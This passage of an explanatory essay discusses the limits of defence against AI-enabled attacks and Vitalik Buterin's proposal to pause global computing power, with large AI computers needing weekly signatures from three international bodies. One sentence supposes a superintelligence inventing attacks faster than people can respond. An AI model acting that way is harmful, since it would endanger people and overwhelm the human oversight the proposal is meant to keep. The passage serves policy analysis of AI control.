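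Some attacks may also have no good defence. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons. Some defensive tools also help attackers. An AI that finds flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to fix could find the same flaws for a blackmailer, and the hospital may take months to install the repairs. Defence could fail altogether against a superintelligence that invents new kinds of attack faster than people can respond.

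Even perfect protection against attack would not prevent the drift case, because people could be safe from viruses, hackers and invading armies and still be unable to change where competition was taking them.

Buterin accepts that decentralised defence may not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he first suggests holding people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Large AI computers would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for all the machines or none, so the signers could not switch off a rival's computers and keep their own running.

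This design would give the signers much less power than a world police force, and it would not affect phones or home computers. It would make a selective shutdown difficult, but the signers could still threaten to stop everyone's machines unless they got their way. People would therefore need to agree on who should sign and how to replace a signer who abused the role.
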